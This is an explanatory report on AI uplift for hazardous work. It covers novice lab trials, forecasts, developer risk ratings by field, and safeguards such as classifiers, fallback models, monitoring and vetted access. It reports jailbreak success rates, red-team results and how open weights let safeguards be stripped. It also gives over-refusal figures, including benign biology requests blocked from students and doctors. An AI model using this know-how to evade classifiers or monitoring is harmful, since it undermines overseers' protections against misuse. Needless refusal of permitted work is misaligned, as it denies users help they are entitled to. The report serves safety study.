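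Those nine people were probably unusual. If success at the DNA and virus tasks had been independent, about 2% of the internet group would have completed both (18% × 12%), but 6.6% completed all three core tasks. The same few participants evidently tended to succeed across the core tasks. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at growing cells.

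AI helped most clearly with growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance across all participants. It was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding compared with 62.5% of the internet-only group.

Because so few people finished the tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all five in a statistical model. It estimated that AI would make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The estimate suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these models and users.

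The AI group also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet-only group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A group that starts more tasks will therefore tend to lead at most of the steps that follow. Still, getting started is an obstacle for a novice, who has to choose an approach and identify the right materials before doing anything at the bench.

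People in the AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, but those who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Four in ten never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less useful, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey some laboratory skills better than text does.

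Earlier hands-on trials were much smaller. In 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot that compared an AI reasoning model with internet access alone, using employees who had no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues describe such studies as short or limited to ten or fewer people. A pilot that small can reveal practical problems with a trial's design, but it can't measure a modest effect.

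### Bad advice on the design task

The DNA task was the only one where the AI group had a lower success rate than the internet group. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right parts and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, even though this seems like the kind of work where AI should help most. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

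The original figures still suggested that laboratory work was the main obstacle. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials and 56 of those appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many had requested several parts, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 33 used the right parts, and 29 of those also used a method that could have worked.

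Therefore, 12 of the 29 viable attempts succeeded, a rate of 41%. If all 56 people had chosen correctly, the same 12 successes would have been a rate of 21%. Lack of manual skill was still a serious obstacle, since more than half of the people with a workable design failed. But a large share of the group had no chance because of mistakes made before the physical work began.

Part of the 41% may be due to the 29 people themselves, since anyone who spotted the right design despite bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis covers only the AI group, so it can't show how many people in the internet group made the same mistakes without AI. The internet group's slightly higher success rate suggests that in this task, the models' wrong answers cancelled out whatever help they gave elsewhere.

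### What people achieved with search alone

Hong and colleagues gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. Both groups had to find a method, work out which equipment it needed and pick the materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The internet group's results therefore show how far novices can get by researching a procedure themselves, without AI.

More than half of the novices learned to grow cells to the required standard without a teacher, using videos, a well-equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. The researchers had expected this to be hard, because people traditionally learn to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by working beside someone experienced. Some skills that specialists regard as tacit can evidently be learned by watching demonstrations and practising.

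The same people did far worse on the other two core tasks, with success rates of 18% and 12%. Instructions for standard procedures like these are widely available, so lack of access to information was probably not the only obstacle. They also had to combine instructions from different sources, recognise which ones applied and carry out a long series of steps without a serious mistake.

No group worked without the internet, so the trial can't show how much of this success came from search and how much from practice. It also can't isolate the contribution of a research agent, because the AI group had both chatbots and ordinary web access. The chatbots' help could have come from the models' weights, from pages the models retrieved, or from both. Neither this trial nor the one by Zhang and colleagues included a group whose AI couldn't search the web. Such a group would show whether retrieval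 helps when the model's weights already contain much of the relevant information.

### What forecasters expected

The laboratory results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how many participants in each group would complete the three core tasks. The 77 were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median predictions.

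| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists overestimated the novices the most, perhaps because people who do a procedure routinely forget how many small things they once had to learn, much as Collins's laser builders didn't realise what a visitor needed to be told. But the virologists may have been the closest on how much difference AI would make. Their median figures imply only a 1.3-fold effect, compared with twofold for the superforecasters.

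After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though nearly half did not change their estimate. Most still expected AI to become more useful in the laboratory, but slowly. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

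If a new trial found a larger effect, with success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. That fivefold increase in success only about doubled their estimate, so they saw laboratory skill as relevant to the risk but far from all of it.

### Why the paper and laboratory results differ

Both trials relied mainly on models from mid-2025, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference. Chance could explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio corresponds to roughly 3.5 times as many right answers, and the lower end of its confidence interval to about 2.4 times. The pooled estimate from the laboratory was 1.4, with an upper limit of 2.6. The ranges just overlap, but the best estimates are far apart. The studies also measured very different things, which is why *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises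 against directly comparing uplift figures from written and laboratory studies.

Written tests and laboratory work differ partly in what counts as success. A correct answer earns the mark on a test but is only one of many steps in the laboratory, where a person can follow good advice for weeks and then ruin the result. They also have to notice details that a test question would supply.

The internet was also a much stronger alternative to AI in the laboratory than on the written tests. The written tests were hard to answer by searching, but the laboratory tasks were standard procedures with plenty of instructions and videos online. AI therefore had less to add in the laboratory. This explanation fits growing cells best, because the internet group did well at it. It fits the other core tasks less well, because the group had plenty of room to improve on them.

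Novices' inability to judge advice is also a bigger problem in a laboratory than on a written test. On a test, novices who can't tell whether the model is right can copy its answer and usually do better than they would have alone. In the laboratory, copying a wrong answer can waste days of work, and the novice may blame their own technique. Hong and colleagues note that a beginner also may not know what to ask next. But physical work gives feedback that a written test does not. If the cells die, the novice knows that something went wrong and can try again.

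Finally, too few people finished the laboratory tasks for the trial to reliably detect a moderate effect. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core work. At the internet group's observed success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its main result still rules out a gain as large as the 22 percentage points they had assumed.

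The laboratory trial is the better guide to what a lone novice could physically do in 2025, though it doesn't forecast a real attempt. The researchers made the work easier by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, and by having participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project. But participants also had only eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions and could not ask anyone for help, which made it harder. Neither trial tested organised groups, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues could turn better information into practical ability by pooling skills and equipment.

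### Trials with newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the design task. The newer models also cope better with poorly written prompts, which novices often write. Both changes suggest that a new laboratory trial could find more uplift.

As a rough estimate for the DNA task, suppose all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the physical work. About 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. That is probably too optimistic, since the 41% comes from people who had already shown good judgement. Still, doubling the completion rate through better advice alone would be a substantial effect. The overall completion rate might rise less, because many of those people would still fail the other core tasks.

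New models come out faster than large laboratory trials can test them. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, says that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new leading models came out while it was running. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker written tests for each new model. The author also warns that a trial measures what participants get out of a model, so it may underestimate what people could do after learning to use it well.

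Developers can test written planning more quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, on an open-weight model released in November 2026, describes a planning trial with 20 people and says laboratory trials are at an early stage. The planning trial's comparison group used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, instead of only the internet. The trial can therefore show whether releasing Beam adds to the help people could already get from an open model, but not how much either model adds to what they could find on the internet.

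## What developers report about deployed systems in each hazardous field

Most uplift trials concern biology, but developers also rate their models' abilities in other hazardous fields. By these ratings, ability has risen most in computer security since early 2025 and more slowly in biology, and developers have reported no comparable rise for nuclear weapons. This is rough evidence against the claim that search weakens safeguards in every field at once, because if a general skill at finding information were enough, ability should have risen in all the fields together.

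### Ratings from February 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI assigns its ratings under the Preparedness Framework, a policy that links a model's release to its dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI released deep research in February 2025, the levels were Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the company could release only models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. To find out the most the model could do, OpenAI tested it with and without browsing and included a version without the final safety training.

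OpenAI rated deep research Medium risk in biology because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices too. Deep research was also the first OpenAI model rated Medium in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded from unclassified evidence that the model could not meaningfully help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

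The table compares those ratings with the ones OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra. The date of the first High rating in cybersecurity comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

| Field | Deep research, February 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Medium, close to High | High (first reached in July 2025) |
| Computer security | Medium | Critical (High first reached in February 2026) |
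| Nuclear weapons | No meaningful help | No separate rating |

The levels mean different things in different fields. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In biology and chemistry, it is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a person. The ratings measure progress in each field against that field's own thresholds, so they can't show which field is now the most dangerous.

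### Four differences between the fields

The claim about every field at once holds only if each field has sources an agent can reach and knowledge it can apply. That depends largely on how much of the knowledge is public, how much is secret, whether an agent can check its attempts on a computer, and whether the work needs scarce materials. The entries below are broad judgements, since nobody has measured these four features on a common scale.

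| Field | Public knowledge | Checking on a computer | Scarce materials | Secret knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Extensive, because medicine uses the same methods | Possible for some designs and analyses, but not for laboratory work | Some | Parts of past weapons programmes |
| Chemistry | Extensive for ordinary chemistry | Possible for some predictions, but not for the physical result | Some, because governments restrict the most dangerous compounds | Parts of military production |
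| Computer security | Extensive, including source code and reports of past flaws | Usually possible, often within seconds | None apart from computing power | Private code and undisclosed flaws |
| Nuclear weapons | Basic physics and general engineering | Limited, because the best test data are secret | Nuclear material above all | Detailed designs and test results |

A research agent helps directly with the first feature, because it can collect what people have published. It can't obtain scarce materials by searching, and it can find secrets that way only if they leak. But secrecy is less of an obstacle when the agent can work out the information by experiment. For example, an agent with a copy of a program can look for undisclosed flaws itself. It can't reproduce detailed nuclear test results this way, because that would take a weapons programme.

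### Biology and chemistry

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with a web browser the model could operate and a tool for running code. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). The rating for GPT-6 Astra is also precautionary. Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of its four written troubleshooting tests when refusals were counted as correct, and OpenAI notes that further laboratory trials could change its conclusion.

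OpenAI tests for Critical ability by asking models to predict laboratory results, mostly from unpublished data that a search could not find. Astra improved little on these tests and missed the threshold on all four. Even with web search, it scored 0.528 on predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, compared with 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol and a threshold of 0.600. On predicting how small changes affect a human protein, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set the thresholds provisionally, partly by surveying experts, so missing them is only moderate evidence of safety.

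Progress was clearer on biology tasks that were mostly computing. SecureBio asked agents to rebuild AI models for biology from the papers describing them. A version of Astra trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The agent had a paper to follow and code it could run and correct.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and holds the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". It called that judgement much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5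 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 assessment agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but criticised how Anthropic had tested it. The decision rested mainly on the opinions of a few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had published no independent check of the evidence. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test gave the model far fewer resources than the people it was compared with, which could have made it look less capable than it was.

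Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees, but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that the company's method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Anthropic's assessment, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes the model as very good at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter. In the expert trial behind this assessment, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These models therefore seem to have become much better at finding knowledge than at judging its importance.

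Brent and McKelvey would object to part of this reasoning because they think safety assessments give too much weight to know-how as a barrier. Developers have partly allowed for that possibility by adding safeguards before they are sure a model needs them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 protections against both known and new weapons, although it judged that the model had reached only the lower threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between the lower and higher thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles.

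There is less evidence on chemistry. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate it together with biology, and OpenAI uses its biology tests as the indicator for both because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A High rating for Astra in "biological and chemical" capability therefore mostly reflects biology. Gupta and colleagues tested chemistry separately in their trial and found expert-level instruction in most of the AI-assisted chemical plans but no material uplift.

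### Nuclear technology

OpenAI reached its 2025 conclusion about nuclear weapons without using classified information, so it could not test some steps in developing a weapon. It said a full evaluation would require help from the US Department of Energy. But it argued that better information would not be enough, because nuclear material and the facilities for enriching or reprocessing it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide.

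The Preparedness section of Astra's system card rates biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not nuclear risks. This omission isn't evidence that newer models give no nuclear help. A current model can presumably find and explain more of the public physics and engineering than deep research could. But its users would face the same shortage of material, and the historical programmes took years to turn designs into weapons even with expert staff.

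Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that check inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer can cover several fields with one safeguard even if the model is much more useful in some than in others.

Radiological weapons need to be assessed separately from nuclear weapons. They spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so they do not require a working nuclear design. They were also the only kind for which Gupta and colleagues found material uplift, which a single rating for "nuclear and radiological" threats could hide.

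### Why computer security moved furthest

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find previously unknown flaws and devise its own attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, if it has suitable tools and access. Part of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 agents.

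In one test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. Experts then realised that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a second test, it found a way to gain higher privileges on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Both tests took place in a laboratory, and OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

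Astra retained some of this ability without the web. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, ran its evaluations without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular did not see either model break into a fully hardened target, and the seven hardest challenges defeated both. Its results were therefore less dramatic than OpenAI's, although the targets and web access differed.

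Some of Astra's success in other tests may have come from memory. It scored 100% on a set of known browser flaws, but in at least one case it used a different historical flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate test, models had to work out how privately written programs function without their source code. Astra solved 99.2% of these challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

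Instant feedback probably explains much of the difference from biology. An agent looking for a software flaw can change an input, run the program, see whether it crashes and try again, without waiting for a person to set up equipment. Trial and error can therefore replace some tacit knowledge, because the agent can discover unwritten details by experiment, as the laser builders did, but far faster.

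Suppose an approach has a 2% chance of working on each independent attempt. An agent that makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Someone who can make only five attempts, because each takes weeks in a laboratory, has a 10% chance. These figures are invented, and real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the benefit of repetition would usually be smaller. But an agent that sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one.

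Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly grade huge numbers of attempts. Security exercises often make that possible, while a laboratory experiment may take weeks to produce one result. Developers can also train models on general programming, which is commercially valuable and teaches many of the skills used in security work.

Computer security also needs no scarce physical materials and has an enormous public record of code and past flaws, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from feedback. The comparison within biology does support feedback as an explanation, because models improved more at running and correcting biological software than at predicting unpublished laboratory results.

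The ratings are therefore evidence against the strongest version of the claim about every field. General search skill can make ignorance a weaker safeguard wherever useful facts are public, but the resulting increase in dangerous ability varies greatly between fields. In the field where models advanced most, much of their ability doesn't depend on search.

### Classifiers and retrieved text

A classifier works the same way whether a dangerous fact came from the model's weights or from a web page. But it has to check the pages the agent retrieves as well as the user's request, because a harmless-looking question can bring back a dangerous document.

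OpenAI uses fast classifiers to flag conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity for a slower reasoning model, which checks the response against a list of risks and blocks it if the risk is too high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the main model's activations as it writes, and pauses the answer if they suggest that harmful content is coming. Activations depend on everything in the context, so this method can in principle respond to a retrieved page even when nothing in the user's wording indicates harm.

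Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifier system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. The system also used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

That system judged inputs and outputs separately. Anthropic then trained a classifier to read both sides of an exchange together, since an answer may look harmless without the question. This more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers but increased compute use by 50%. Anthropic reduced compute use by screening all traffic with a lightweight probe on the model's activations and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful check.

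The combined system adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk weakness but no universal jailbreak (one that works across many different requests). These results are strong, but they come from Anthropic's own testing programme, and an attacker may have more time than the red-teamers did.

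A system can also have a low overall refusal rate but refuse specialists often. If one query in a thousand came from a professional biologist, a system could refuse half of those queries and still refuse only 0.05% of the total.

SecureBio's results for OpenAI show this trade-off within biology. SecureBio tested the safeguarded versions of both models on benign requests and on requests it thought they should refuse.

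| Model | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra let through about half as many harmful requests but refused nearly five times as many benign ones. SecureBio counted vague or incomplete replies as refusals if they did not really answer the question. Replies that did answer could still differ greatly in how dangerous they were.

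OpenAI thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one missed response matters less than a pattern of them. If a project needed ten answers, and each had an independent 17.1% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all ten on the first attempt would be about two in 100 million. But failures are unlikely to be independent, because one weakness in a safeguard may let many requests through. An attacker who is refused can also try again. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on developers noticing persistent attempts.

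Refusal by the main model is still a useful first layer of defense. On a fixed set of biological jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI chose prompts that had defeated its earlier models. The cheaper models in Astra's family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, refused less often than Astra, at 85.8% and 73.8%.

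### Fallback to a weaker model

A developer can pass a request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable, the public version of the model it offers to vetted users as Mythos. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked from the stronger model. This allowed people in other fields to use Fable while Anthropic worked on a more precise classifier.

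The fallbacks were a problem for students, patients and doctors as well as researchers. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Everyday health and educational questions now reach Fable much more often. But as of August 2026, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

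Falling back to a weaker model removes only the stronger model's extra ability. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, so Opus 5 also needs safeguards against misuse. When Fable 5 launched, its fallback was the older Opus 4.8, which CyberScoop described as still offering impressive, though not unique, help with computer security.

A fallback model with web access can also look up some of the information it lacks. Sending questions to a weaker model should therefore work better where the stronger model's advantage is in judgement or long technical work than where it is in recalling a few documented facts. If both models can find and use the same page, the switch may make little difference.

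### Vetted users and monitored accounts

Developers can give scientists and security researchers fuller access after checking who they are and what they need. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two such programmes, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity. Approved organisations can use Mythos, while everyone else gets the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

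OpenAI reports that Astra, with its standard safeguards, completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating a small attack to demonstrate a software flaw. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. On tasks that involved simulating an attack to test an organisation's defences, it completed 7.4% with standard safeguards and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue. The model had the necessary ability in both cases, so the difference came from what it was permitted to do rather than what it knew.

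The defenders' version was still restricted, and it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more general cyber requests. OpenAI also requires individual users to turn on stronger account security, because an attacker who takes over a trusted account would gain its permissions.

A developer can have a strong classifier in its main product and leave a large gap elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The report does not show how many of those exchanges, if any, helped someone cause harm.

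OpenAI monitors accounts for patterns that a single exchange may not reveal. It can respond to repeated risky requests by adding monitoring, making the model more cautious, asking the user to apply for trusted access, or suspending the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can label requests by user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company.

Monitoring has led Anthropic to act against some users. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases from a September 2026 report in which researchers used Claude for advanced biology with possible military uses. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the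 Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report in advance, described the findings as examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI.

These users were researchers, so the cases show that skilled people, not only novices, want help from AI. Nobody knows how many cases Anthropic missed, so the share of such activity it catches is unknown. Enforcement is also difficult because a vaccine project and a weapons project may involve similar questions.

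Monitoring can also reduce privacy. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Keeping past conversations makes patterns easier to investigate, but some companies may be unwilling to share confidential work on those terms.

### Limiting what an agent can find

While the measures above control what a model does with information, others try to keep the information out of reach. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity. It also restricted the agent's code tool to a narrow set of downloads, mainly to prevent data theft through malicious web pages.

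Blocking a dangerous site barely disrupts an agent's normal work if the site has few legitimate uses. Blocking works less well when the useful facts are in ordinary scientific papers, textbooks and forums, because the agent needs those sources for its normal work. Other sites may also have copies of the blocked material. A user can open a blocked page and paste its text into the conversation, so developers still need to check the context.

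OpenAI also limits what it publishes in the first place. When Astra found flaws in real software, the company withheld the product names and attack details while the maintainers worked on repairs. It shares its detailed biological threat scenarios only with selected outside experts, and it leaves information that could help attackers out of the public summary of its safeguards.

Withholding information protects against every AI agent, including those whose developers take no precautions, but it can't do much about facts that people have already published and copied. Its value also varies by field. A software company may need to keep a flaw secret only until users have installed the fix, although an AI could find the flaw in the meantime. A biological finding may stay dangerous for years, because there is often no equivalent of a software update.

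Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. The dispute over Anthropic's CB-2 assessment arose partly because reviewers could judge only the evidence Anthropic had published. Giving independent assessors confidential access would address some of that problem without making the details public.

### Models with downloadable weights

Most of these protections disappear once people can download a model's weights and run it themselves.

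| Safeguard | What happens when users have the weights |
|---|---|
| Classifiers and fallback | Users can leave them out |
| Vetted access and account monitoring | The developer can no longer enforce them |
| Blocked sources | Users can connect a different search tool |
| Refusal training | It remains at first, but further training can remove it |
| Pretraining data filtering | The knowledge stays absent, but the model can read about it |
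| Limits on publishing | They still work, because they do not depend on the model |

A company that hosts an open-weight model can add classifiers and monitor accounts on its own service, but these measures don't cover the copies that other people run. Data filtering is one of the few safeguards left for those copies, and *Deep Ignorance* found that it is weaker when the model is given the missing text.

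Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated from general benchmark scores in December 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed models by about three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) found a larger gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

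If the cybersecurity gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match Astra's September 2026 abilities by about March or April 2027. This projection is rough because benchmarks don't capture every ability and developers may choose not to release such a model's weights. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware, although people can rent it.

In biology, open-weight models have probably reached roughly the level that led OpenAI to adopt its precautionary High rating in July 2025. The open-weight model that Wallace and colleagues tested with a browser that summer scored about as well as o3. Restrictions on the newest closed models therefore provide only temporary protection against the abilities of older ones, although a similar score does not establish the same practical uplift.

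The delay is most useful where people can prepare during it. Software companies can use restricted models to find and fix flaws before open-weight models become equally capable, which is one purpose of giving defenders early access. Biological defences such as vaccines and disease monitoring usually take longer to improve, so a delay of a few months gives less protection.
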